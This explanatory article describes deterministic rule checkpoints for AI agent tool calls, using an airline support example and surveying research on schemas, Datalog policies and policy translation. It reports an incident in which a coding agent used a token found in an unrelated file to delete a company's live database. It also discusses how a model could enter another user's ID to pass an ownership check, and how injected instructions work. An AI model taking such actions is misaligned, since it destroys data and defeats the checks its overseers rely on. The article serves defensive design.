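# Separating a Language Model's Intent from Deterministic Execution: Rule-Checked Actions as a Guardrail for AI Agents

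## What it means to separate a model's proposals from their execution

A language model agent is a program in which a language model acts on the world by calling tools, for example to look up a booking, send an email or delete a file. In the simplest agents, the surrounding software runs whatever call the model writes. The alternative is to treat each call as a proposal, which an ordinary program with no language model inside it checks against written rules before anything runs. Computer security has used this principle for half a century, but it is fairly new for agents, where one common name for it is a symbolic guardrail.

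An accident in April 2026 illustrates what such a check is for. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. In an unrelated file, the agent found an API token, a digital key that lets one piece of software command another. It used the token to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database.

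Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that the deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume. Railway recovered the data within half an hour of its chief executive contacting PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, but by then the business had been in chaos for more than a day. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its servers ran the request immediately because it carried a valid token. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours and offered an undo button, but the older route that the agent used had no delay until Railway added one after the incident. A one-line rule that blocks any request to delete a volume until a person confirms it would have been enough here, and applying it requires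 no insight into what the agent was trying to do.

### The loop with and without a checkpoint

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop that most agents share. At each step, the model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Some agents have broad tools, such as a command line or a web browser, while others serve a single business function and have only the tools for it.

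The example throughout is an agent of the narrow kind, which an airline uses for customer support. User 17 has logged in. The booking database holds these tickets, among others:

| Ticket | Owner | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 204 | user 17 | Paris, 3 May, unflown, 180 dollars |
| 206 | user 17 | Paris, 13 May, unflown, 180 dollars |
| 208 | user 17 | Rome, unflown, 180 dollars |
| 410 | user 17 | first leg already flown |
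| 305 | user 22 | someone else's ticket |

Suppose user 17 asks the agent to cancel a Paris trip and gives the ticket number, wrongly, as 305. In the plain loop this happens:

1. The model writes the tool call cancel_ticket(305).
2. The call is well formed and the function exists, so the surrounding software runs it.
3. The database marks ticket 305 as cancelled and returns a success message.
4. The model tells user 17 that the trip is off.

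User 22 has now lost a flight, and user 17 still holds both Paris tickets but believes one is gone. The outcome would be the same if the model had gotten a digit wrong, or if user 17 had typed 305 out of malice.

A checkpoint in the loop is the place in the software that every proposal must pass through before it can be executed. The program that applies the rules there is the symbolic layer.

1. The model writes cancel_ticket(305). Nothing runs yet.
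2. The symbolic layer reads the user's identity from the login session (17) and the ticket's owner from the booking database (22).
3. The rule requires the two to be equal. They differ, so the symbolic layer refuses and the cancellation function never starts.
4. The refusal goes back to the model in place of a result, with a reason: this ticket does not belong to the logged-in user.
5. The model looks up the tickets of user 17, asks which Paris trip the user means, and proposes cancel_ticket(204).
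6. Ticket 204 belongs to user 17 and nobody has flown on it. If the airline also wants a customer's consent before any cancellation, the symbolic layer shows user 17 a confirmation box, waits for the click, and only then lets the tool run.

The system can approve a proposal, reject it with a reason, or send a person a question about it.

The facts come from the login session and the database. This text calls these two sources, together with the symbolic layer's own records, the trusted state. Hong and colleagues illustrate the ownership rule with the function `cancel_ticket(user, ticket)` and a check that the user is the ticket's owner. The check works only if the session fills in the user, because a model that filled it in could enter the owner's ID, 22, and pass.

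The confirmation also has to bypass the model. Hong and colleagues distinguish a confirmation that a rule triggers from one that the model starts. The distinction matters because if the model asks the question and reports the answer, the "yes" is just more model output. In a post that Leib quotes, Crane likewise responded to the loss of the database by asking for a confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent".

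When a check refuses an action, the reason it returns should be specific enough for the model to correct itself, though it should probably not name user 22, since that would leak another customer's data. Hong and colleagues think this feedback is one reason agents behind such checks complete at least as many tasks as agents without them. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) builds a scheme for coding agents around the same step. When a check fails, the scheme leaves the task's recorded progress unchanged, adds the error message to the text the model reads, and has the model try again until it passes or uses up a fixed number of retries. Without that limit, a model that keeps proposing cancel_ticket(305) could loop forever.

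The airline can't determine from any of this whether user 17 wanted to cancel the trip on 3 May or the one on 13 May. The rules allow both cancellations, so the checkpoint would pass either.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the checkpoint

Developers usually give an agent its rules in the prompt, the text that the model reads before the conversation starts. τ²-Bench, a widely used set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes its airline policy in the prompt. Under one rule, the agent must not help once a passenger has flown any part of a trip, as with ticket 410 in the example. Hong and colleagues point out that an agent in this benchmark can cancel such a ticket anyway, because the rule is only in the prompt and the cancellation tool does not enforce it.

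A rule in a prompt is an input to the model that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. With a good model the shift is large, but no step in the software compares the rule with the action. If the model writes cancel_ticket(410) after a long, confusing conversation or a passenger's persuasive argument, the call runs even if it breaks the rule. In Hong and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, which an airline would still find hard to accept.

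With a checkpoint, every call must satisfy the same rule before it can reach the tool. The program looks up ticket 410, finds that a leg has already been flown, and blocks the call. The ticket stays valid even if the model repeats the call.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. Let s be the state of the system, which records who owns each ticket, which legs passengers have flown and who has cancelled what. Let a be an action, δ(s, a) the state that results from it, and Φ the rules that every state must satisfy. The checkpoint executes a only if δ(s, a) satisfies Φ. If the starting state satisfies Φ, then by induction so does every state the agent can reach. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds however capable the model is and even if it makes mistakes or tries to break the rules. Wu and colleagues treat the model as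 an attacker that knows all the rules.

The argument requires that δ correctly describes what the action will do and that nothing changes the state without going through the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the model cannot get around the checkpoint or rewrite its rules. In a real system, somebody has to make these assumptions true. Wu and colleagues also claim that a model restrained only by its training must reach a forbidden state under attack, because the behaviour of such models is undecidable. That doesn't follow, because undecidability means that no general procedure settles the question for every system, and a particular system may still be safe. The case for a checkpoint needs only the weaker point that nobody can currently show that a given model will never propose a forbidden action.

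A checkpoint can stop an agent from disobeying a rule, but it doesn't help if the rule covers the wrong thing. The PocketOS accident illustrates this weakness. Crane said that the company had configured explicit safety rules for the agent. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reprints the agent's account of itself after the deletion, which quotes one of these rules as forbidding "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. (Git is the program developers use to keep track of versions of their code.) Gizmodo warns that a chatbot's confession is no evidence about who or what was at fault, and even the wording of the rule is second-hand. If the wording is right, though, copying the rule into a checkpoint would not have saved the database, because deleting a volume at Railway is not a git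 command. A human colleague would have understood the spirit of the instruction, but a program that compares the command with a list would have found no match and let it through.

### "Neural", "symbolic" and the neighbouring approaches

A neural component, such as the agent's language model, learns its behaviour from data. A symbolic component applies explicit rules to explicit facts, so a person can read the rule, look up the facts and work out the answer by hand. Hong and colleagues call the first inductive and the second deductive. "Neuro-symbolic" has broader uses in AI research, but Thompson's paper defines it as a software architecture that joins neural generation to symbolic verification, which fits agents well. Thompson reserves the word "agent" for the deterministic program in charge and treats the language model as part of that program's environment, to be observed and checked.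 Here, "agent" has its ordinary meaning of a model acting through its tools.

One of the two other main ways developers control an agent is to train the model itself, for instance on human ratings of its answers, so that it becomes less likely to write cancel_ticket(305) in the first place. Training can improve behaviour that no rule anticipated, but it can't guarantee that the model will never write that call.

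The other way is to use a model-based judge, a second language model or a classifier that reads the proposed action, and often the conversation too, and returns a verdict. A judge can sit at the same point in the loop as the symbolic layer, but it reaches its verdict differently. If user 17 explains at length that ticket 305 belongs to a spouse who has agreed, a judge may be convinced, but the explanation can't affect the symbolic layer's comparison of 17 with 22.

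Many systems combine programmed checks with a language model's output. In GuardAgent, a language model writes the checking code. In NeMo Guardrails, developers program the rules, but the system calls judge models when it applies them. Hong and colleagues class both as neural because the result still depends on what a model writes. That seems right when a model writes a new rule for each request, but too strict when a model drafted the rule once and a person then reviewed and froze it, because such a rule runs like any other code.

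### Where the design comes from

The central idea dates from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them might be hostile, and all of them could run their own programs. Anderson's panel concluded that whatever controls the execution of programs had to limit each program to the data and devices its user was entitled to. The panel called this mechanism a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table of permissions, such as "read" or "write", for each user and program. An AI agent acting for a user presents much the same problem as a program run by one of the Air Force's users.

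Anderson makes three demands of the mechanism:

- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless. For an agent that can edit files, this means that the rules must not live in a file it can edit.
- **It must always be invoked.** Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery, and somebody has to verify it as carefully as the check itself.
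- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report then compares GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, with these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, for example to read a file, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could be counted as the check, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. The same argument applies to a language model that checks its own actions, since the model is larger by many orders of magnitude and harder to read. Anderson also acknowledges that a reference monitor depends on assumptions, above all that the system has identified its users correctly, so the airline's checkpoint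 would let someone who had stolen user 22's password cancel ticket 305.

Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned these ideas into design principles that universities still teach; Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the original page for a security course. Complete mediation generalizes the demand that the check always be invoked: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Railway's 48-hour delay failed this requirement because it covered the dashboard but left another route unguarded. Least privilege means that every program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account, although, as Abdelwahab concedes, Railway also offered single-project tokens but had not made the choice obvious. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever no rule permits. A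 list of permitted commands would have blocked the agent's deletion because the deletion would not have been on it, whereas a list of forbidden git commands contained nothing that matched it.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must send the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The computer then checks the proof with a short, simple procedure. Finding a proof can be slow and difficult, but the supplier does that work, and checking the proof is quick. The owner has to trust the policy and the checker, but not the supplier. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

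A language model is like such a stranger, capable but of uncertain reliability. However, Necula's receiver checks a finished program once and can then run it many times without further checks, while an agent picks each action based on the last result, so the check must be repeated at every step. Wu and colleagues also differ from Necula in not asking the model for a proof, because a proof that a model writes might describe something other than the action that runs. Their system derives the formula to be checked from the executable action itself.

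## Choosing the form in which the model states an action

A checkpoint can apply a rule only to what it can read in the proposal. To check who owns a ticket, it has to find the ticket number. That number is in a known place in cancel_ticket(204), but it may not appear at all if the model proposes a command that runs a script to edit the booking database. Developers therefore have to decide how much the model may express before they write any rules. The table compares four options, from most to least restrictive, for user 17's request to cancel a Paris trip.

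| Form | What the model writes | What the symbolic layer can read | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of intents | `cancel_a_trip` | one entry from a list that the developers wrote | any request that is not on the list |
| Typed tool call | `cancel_ticket(204)` | the function and each argument | any action that has no tool |
| Plan or small program | list the tickets, cancel the Paris one, email a receipt | the calls and their order, but not values that appear only during the run | the freedom to change course midway |
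| Shell command or raw web request | `POST /bookings/update`, with contents of the model's choosing | text whose effect depends on the system that receives it | very little |

### From a fixed menu to a free command

When the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, it only picks an entry, and ordinary code builds the action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a "switch" statement, which selects one of several prepared branches in a program. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the settings page for passwords or payment details. The results never go back to the model, so an attacker cannot use them for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model reads.

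At the airline, the model would return `cancel_a_trip`, and code would look up user 17's unflown tickets and show a button for each of 204, 206 and 208. The model would have no way to mention ticket 305. The user would also show which Paris trip they mean by pressing a button, which a check on `cancel_ticket(204)` can't determine. However, somebody has to foresee every request, and the list probably wouldn't include "Move my 3 May trip to June unless that costs more than a new ticket".

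The search-software company Elastic describes a looser variant for online shops. The model reduces a customer's message to a short phrase such as "cheap chocolate without peanuts". Fixed code matches the phrase to stored rules that set a price limit, restrict the results to chocolate and exclude peanuts. The code then builds the database query. The model has no access to the database's structure, so it can't invent a field. Elastic argues that prompt injection fails here because a phrase that matches no rule produces no query. However, the same article also mentions using an ordinary search for phrases that match no rule. That may be tolerable for a product search, but an airline couldn't handle cancellation requests that way.

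In a typed tool call, the model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. The symbolic layer can read each argument separately, so it can check rules about owners or amounts. If the airline has no tool for changing a passenger's name, the agent can't change one, however reasonable the request. Developers can also vary the set of tools during a conversation. In Agent Script, a Salesforce language for defining business agents, developers can attach a condition to an action, and the platform hides the action from the model while the condition is false. In a bank-transfer example, the model can't see the transfer action until code has validated the accounts and the amount.

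A plan states several calls at once. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that writes an email to John's address. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a program can compare such a plan with fixed policies before any of it runs, and how writing the plan before the model reads untrusted data also gives some protection against injected instructions. The symbolic layer can check the recipient and the combination of calls, but not the body of the email, which is still blank.

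The airline example has the same gap. A plan for "cancel my Paris trip" might list the user's tickets and then call cancel_ticket(x), where x is whatever Paris ticket the list contains. The checkpoint can't verify who owns x until x has a value, so it has to check the cancellation again when the plan reaches that step. The plan also works only if the user has a single Paris ticket. User 17 has two, and a fixed plan has no step for asking which one to cancel. A small program could include a branch for that case, but then the symbolic layer must check every branch. Loops are harder to check because their code may not show how many tickets they will cancel.

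Shell commands allow the widest range of actions, because the model can run anything a developer could type at a command line. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the Brazilian company Zup built for its own developers. The team found the shell tool to be both the most useful and the most dangerous, since the agent needs it to run tests and build software but can also use it to erase a directory. Zup can block the tool, block particular commands or require a developer's approval. The team warns that restricting one tool achieves little if another can do the same thing. For instance, an agent that may not use the file editor can often overwrite a file from the shell.

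Lists of forbidden commands also miss some actions because the same effect can be written in many ways. A rule against `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a directory, won't match a Python script that deletes the same files. Finding out what a command touches requires tracing it as it runs. The proof by Wu and colleagues that a checkpoint keeps the system in permitted states assumes that every action arrives in a fixed formal notation, and free-form shell commands are among the hardest actions to translate into such a notation.

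Narrowing a tool can also make the agent more reliable. Zup's editing tool takes a file name, the old text and the new text, because models that rewrote whole files tended to drop parts of them. In the team's experience, working on tools like this improved reliability more than working on prompts did.

### Checking a call against its schema

A typed tool call usually reaches the checkpoint as text in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. A schema is a machine-readable description of the form that this text must have. For the cancellation tool it could be:

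```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "ticket_id": { "type": "integer" } },
  "required": ["ticket_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The program then works through these steps and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. It parses the text. A missing bracket is enough for a refusal.
2. It looks up the function name. If the model invents `delete_booking`, there is nothing to call.
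3. It checks that every required field is present, so a cancellation without a ticket number fails.
4. It checks the types. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives a typical error, the text "2" in quotation marks where the tool expects the number 2.
5. It looks for fields that the schema does not list. A call with `"ticket_id": 204, "waive_fee": true` fails here.
6. It applies the rules to the parsed values, and if they pass, it hands exactly those values to the tool.

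The schema's last line is easy to leave out, but without it a JSON schema accepts extra fields. Suppose the cancellation function still accepts `waive_fee`, left over from a version for airline staff, and no rule mentions it because the person who wrote the rules had never heard of it. If the model included that field, every rule would pass and the airline would lose its fee. Similarly, if the model sent the list [204, 305] instead of one number, a carelessly written ownership rule might check only the first entry and let both cancellations through. Rules are written for particular fields of particular types, and passing them doesn't show that any other input is safe. The program therefore rejects such input before it applies the rules. Trying to interpret the input would be riskier, because the tool might interpret it differently.

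The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, requires the server that offers a tool to validate all inputs (*Tools*, 2026). The standard treats an error such as an unknown tool name as a fault in the request itself, which models are less likely to fix. For an error such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns a tool result that explains the problem so that the model can correct it.

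Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates that a specific error message can help an agent correct a rejected action. In a mock bank where transfers above 10,000 dollars need an approval code, Caldeira sent a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code to two versions of the same tool. One version mentioned the requirement only in its description, and the agent got back "transfer rejected" and stopped. The other had the requirement in its schema, so the validator's error named the missing field, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on the second attempt. Caldeira left out the code on purpose, so the demonstration doesn't show how often models forget it. The schema also stopped the incomplete transfer before it reached the bank's ledger, but the ledger's own check rejected the transfer when the schema didn't include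 the requirement.

Some providers enforce the schema while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode in which the software restricts each next token (a word or piece of a word) to those that keep the call valid. The checkpoint should still validate the call, since some callers may not have this mode switched on.

None of this stops cancel_ticket(305), which is well formed. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) counted malformed calls separately from calls that fit the schema but were wrong for the task. When they replaced prose descriptions of the tools with schemas, the model made fewer malformed calls but no fewer wrong ones. The model had only half a billion parameters and completed none of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

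### Who supplies each argument

A schema fixes an argument's type but not where its value comes from. The ownership test, `user_id == ticket.user`, therefore proves that the user owns the ticket only if `user_id` comes from the login session. If the model fills in `user_id`, the test proves only that the model supplied the owner's ID.

The implementation in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) leaves this gap open. The original cancel_ticket in τ²-Bench takes only a ticket number, and the guarded version adds user_id. In an earlier version of the paper, the stated purpose is to verify "that the requester owns the reservation". But user_id is an ordinary tool parameter, and the model fills it in.

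Their method for counting violations in unguarded runs confirms this. When the model proposes a cancellation, they pause the run, show the model the tool with the extra parameter and have it make the call again. If the model can't supply the value, they count the run as unsafe. They don't describe checking the value against a login. The benchmark expects the agent to collect the user's details in conversation, so there may have been no login to check.

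The check still catches an agent that has the correct user ID, 17, but picks the wrong ticket, which is probably a common mistake. It doesn't catch an agent that accepts a customer's false claim to be user 22, or one that enters whatever ID makes the call succeed. Retries make the last case more plausible, because a refusal that explains the mismatch also shows the model what to change. Hong and colleagues state that their guarded agents cannot break the enforced rules. For this rule, that is true only of the test as coded, and an airline needs a stronger rule that also covers these two cases.

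The fix is to remove user_id from the schema. The model writes cancel_ticket(204), the program rejects any call that includes a user_id, and the checkpoint adds user ID 17 from the login session before it applies the rule. The model can still supply the ticket number, because it only identifies a ticket, and the checkpoint looks up everything else. In general, the model can choose what to act on, but any fact that a rule relies on should come from the trusted state. That includes the refund amount, which is 180 dollars in the database, and the record that the user clicked "confirm".

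Developers can make the same mistake with other kinds of value:

- **Identifiers.** The Model Context Protocol keeps no session between calls, so a tool that has to remember a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the model passes it back later. The standard calls this identifier "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call whether the caller may use it.
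- **Conditions.** Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks a hidden action.
- **Approvals.** Caldeira's demonstration prints the approval code in the schema, where the model can read it. Caldeira notes that a real bank would verify the approval on its own server.

### What specific tools achieve without rules

Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of changing only the interface. They ran GPT-5 with two sets of tools on MedAgentBench, a set of test tasks for an assistant that works with electronic medical records. One set had only generic GET and POST tools for reading and sending data over the web, and the model composed each request itself. The other had eight specific tools, one for each kind of request that the benchmark's records system accepts. With both sets, the prompt included the safety rules, and the software recorded violations without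 blocking them. In the adversarial tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule.

| | Generic GET and POST | Eight specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, 300 ordinary tasks | 39% | 23% |
| Could not be classified, ordinary tasks | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Violations, 50 adversarial tasks | 78% | 62% |
| Success rate, ordinary tasks | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Violations fell by 16 percentage points in both groups of tasks, although nothing blocked the model from committing them. The unclassified runs can't explain the fall on ordinary tasks, since counting them all as violations would widen the gap. The counting method might explain some of it, because a run also counts as unsafe when the model can't supply an extra value on request. Hong and colleagues report no significance test between these two sets of tools. On ordinary tasks, a difference of about 48 in 300 is unlikely to be chance.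 The difference of 8 in 50 on adversarial tasks could be chance, and so could the drop in success of about 15 in 300.

The eight tools cover the same requests as the original benchmark, so the improvement probably doesn't come from removing dangerous actions. Named tools with described arguments may make it easier for the model to identify which rule in the prompt applies. Even so, the agent broke a rule in almost a quarter of ordinary tasks and in most adversarial ones, which is far too often for a hospital. The more important benefit of specific tools is that they make rules easier to check in software. A check on prescriptions can run whenever the medication-ordering tool is called and take the patient and dose from named fields, whereas with a generic POST it would first have to identify the request as a prescription from its address and contents.

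## Writing the rules

Once an agent acts through typed calls such as cancel_ticket(410), someone has to turn the company's policy into conditions on those calls. Policies written for human staff rely on readers to fill in gaps, and most of the work is finding those gaps and deciding how to fill them.

### From a sentence to a condition

In the airline policy of τ²-Bench, the agent must not help once a passenger has flown any part of a trip. Before a program can apply this rule, the airline has to settle several questions:

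1. Which calls does the rule cover? "Must not help" could even rule out answering a question about baggage. Suppose the airline decides that it means cancelling or changing a ticket.
2. Which facts decide the matter? The booking database lists the legs of each ticket and gives each leg a status.
3. When does a leg count as flown? The passenger might still be in the air, or might have checked in and then missed the flight. Suppose a leg counts from the moment gate staff scan the boarding pass.
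4. How many flown legs does it take? "Any part" means that one is enough.
5. What if the record is incomplete? If a fault has erased a ticket's legs from the database, a program that only looks for flown legs will find none and allow the cancellation.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. The ban on cancelling could look like this:

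```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, ticket), LegOf(leg, ticket), Flown(leg).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". The symbolic layer refuses action *a* if *a* cancels a ticket, some leg belongs to that ticket, and the passenger has flown that leg. The database lists a flown leg for ticket 410, so the layer refuses to cancel it. It lists none for ticket 204, so this rule doesn't block the cancellation. Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the recorded facts as false, so a missing record counts as "not flown", and the airline needs a second rule to block the cancellation of any ticket whose legs or statuses are missing.

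The same steps don't work on "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", an instruction that Hong and colleagues found in one benchmark. It doesn't identify any call, the database has no field for "unsafe", and two employees could disagree about whether a given request is unsafe. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between instructions in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. Code can check whether a paragraph contains a given keyword, but they use a language model to decide whether its tone is positive, because that is a matter of judgement.

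Sometimes a narrower rule can replace a vague one. A rule in τ²-Bench prohibits the agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, but leaves open what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check for that word, but a customer who writes "I want something back for the delay" can't be compensated until they reply with it.

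*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to the vague aim of doing only what the user asked. High-risk calls, such as cancelling or deleting, need a matching word in the user's request. Payments and emails can go only to destinations that the user named or that are in the organisation's directory. At the airline, a word match would block "I can't make it to Paris, please refund me" if "refund" wasn't on the list of accepted words. It would also accept "don't cancel my Paris trip" as a request to cancel. Rules like these are still useful against an attacker who hides instructions in a web page, because the attacker can't change what the user typed.

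### Six kinds of rule

Hong and colleagues list six kinds of rule that can constrain an agent without a model's judgement. They took some from earlier research on agents and added others that suited the policies they were studying. The airline could use all six:

| Kind of rule | Example at the airline | What the software relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and state check | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the logged-in user | the call's arguments, the login session and the database |
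| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid call to an airline tool nor a message to the user | the form of the output |
| Order constraint | Block all other tools until the login tool has succeeded | a record of earlier calls |
| Information flow | Keep user 22's details away from an agent that is serving user 17 | labels that show where data came from |
| Enforced user confirmation | Before cancelling ticket 204, show user 17 a confirmation box | a click that the software itself records |
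| Fixed response template | After the cancellation, show a standard summary with the ticket number and the 180-dollar refund | values from the database |

With a response template, the model doesn't write the official summary, so the summary can't promise a refund of 280 dollars. The template doesn't block any action, and the model could still promise the refund in its next message, so the airline should tell customers which of the two messages counts.

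A single policy sentence can require more than one kind of rule. "Refund customers who have proved their identity and agreed to the amount" requires an order constraint for the login, a confirmation for the agreement and a state check on the amount. Argument and state checks alone cover 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy, 65% in a policy for an in-car voice assistant and 47% in one for a medical-records assistant.

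### How much of a policy can become rules

The percentages come from the second of two surveys by Hong and colleagues. The first covered 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61% of which give the agent no policy. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told to put safety above obedience. Another 24% state only goals, like the instruction about unsafe requests. Seven of the 80 contain requirements specific enough to check, and five were too unclear to classify.

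Unwritten standards can also be inconsistent. Hong and colleagues planned to reconstruct written policies for 20 benchmarks from the behaviour each one rewards, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. For example, no sensible rule produces the results expected in two tasks from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that manage customer relations. In one, the agent must refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions". In the other, it must answer almost the same question, which begins "after assessing recent discussions".

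A benchmark can have good reason to omit a policy. For example, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests unprompted can't include an instruction to refuse them. Benchmarks also reflect what researchers study, and companies may have much more detailed manuals. Still, the survey suggests that written rules are practical for narrow agents, whose tools and tasks someone can list in advance. All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the whole agent are about narrow agents, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules.

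For the second survey, Hong and colleagues took three policies, removed sentences that only give information or that no agent could fulfil, and checked whether at least one of the six kinds of rule could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Policy | Who wrote it | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | the benchmark's developers | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench, in-car assistant | the benchmark's developers | 18 | 17 (94%) |
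| MedAgentBench, medical records | language models | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks, meaning any check other than order constraints and information flow. The other five are all in the medical policy. No rule could enforce another 33 requirements, which include demands about tone and bans on made-up information.

MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then produced 5,138 candidates, which sampling and merging reduced to another 38 requirements. This kept the team's preferences out of the policy, but a hospital might write a very different one. Without the medical policy, the enforceable share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%, so the overall figure depends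 heavily on which policies are included. The overall figure also counts a minor rule the same as one that protects a patient's life.

An enforceable requirement can still be hard to write as a rule. For the medical assistant, the team implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Of the other 11, one was already part of the benchmark, and ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Checking the units would be simple, but someone would have to compile the list of drugs and their units.

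### Who translates the policy

The obvious people to write the rules are those who know both the business and the rule language, but few people know both. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) name this shortage as an obstacle to their system, AgenticRei, whose policies are written in a specialised logic. The amount of policy text to translate is another obstacle. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a pipeline of language models that translated the Asian Institute of Technology's policies into machine-checkable constraints. The 1,663 sentences in the documents yielded 443 rules.

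A language model can draft the rules once, for people to review, or draft new ones for every request. Su and colleagues' checker drafts new ones, using a model to extract the constraints from each instruction and write code to check those that code can decide. This suits instructions that nobody has seen before, but nobody reviews the result, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the model can hallucinate at each step. An airline applies the same policy to every customer, so it can translate the policy into rules once, correct the draft and reuse it unchanged.

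ShieldAgent also extracts rules from policy documents. According to Joshi and colleagues, it turns the rules into logical constraints on the order of events and then applies probabilistic inference to the agent's actions. Its verdicts therefore lack the certainty of a plain rule check, even if it extracts the rules perfectly.

Palumbo and colleagues, who also let a model translate policies into Datalog, identify three ways in which a translation can go wrong. All of them could happen to the rule about flown tickets:

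- The model leaves something out. It checks only the last leg of the trip, so ticket 410 passes.
- The model adds a rule that the policy doesn't contain. It bans cancellations on the day of departure, perhaps because many airlines do.
- The model misstates a condition. It replaces "flown" with "the departure time has passed", and a passenger whose flight is delayed can't cancel.

They remedy this by comparing the two texts in both directions, to check that every requirement has at least one rule and every rule has a basis in the policy. A mismatch can also expose an ambiguity in the policy, which the company then has to resolve.

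### How often translations go wrong

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives the most detailed error counts. Its system, NGAC-IR, translates sentences about who may do what into a format standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each sentence, a language model fills in a fixed template with the person, action, resource and any condition. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then converts the template into rules. A language model then compares each rule, written back into plain English, with the original sentence and flags mismatches for a person to review.

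Habib and colleagues judged 95.7% of the translations faithful across 714 policy sentences from documents about a health-records system, a course-registration system and a conference system. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing contains another, so the rule was lost. In seven others it gave a duty the wrong trigger, in four it dropped a condition, and in one it named the wrong object. The remaining error came from an empty sentence.

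The headline figure for faithful translations includes those with a minor problem. Only 77.0% of the translations had no problem. A name that is too general can count as a minor problem, but it can matter a great deal in access control, because a "patient record" reveals far more than a "patient identifier". The researchers marked the translations themselves with help from a language model, although they didn't know which system had produced which output.

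The English comparison and five simple programmed checks flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. The programmed checks cover errors that the comparison misses, such as a duty that the model recorded only as one thing containing another. If reviewers corrected every flagged sentence, five sentences with serious errors would remain, or about one in 140. That seems good enough for a first draft, but an airline would still want a person to read every rule that protects money or personal data. Checks on form alone do much worse, because a rule that grants too much access is still well formed. When researchers deliberately made 120 correct rules too broad, an earlier system's structural tests caught only 11.

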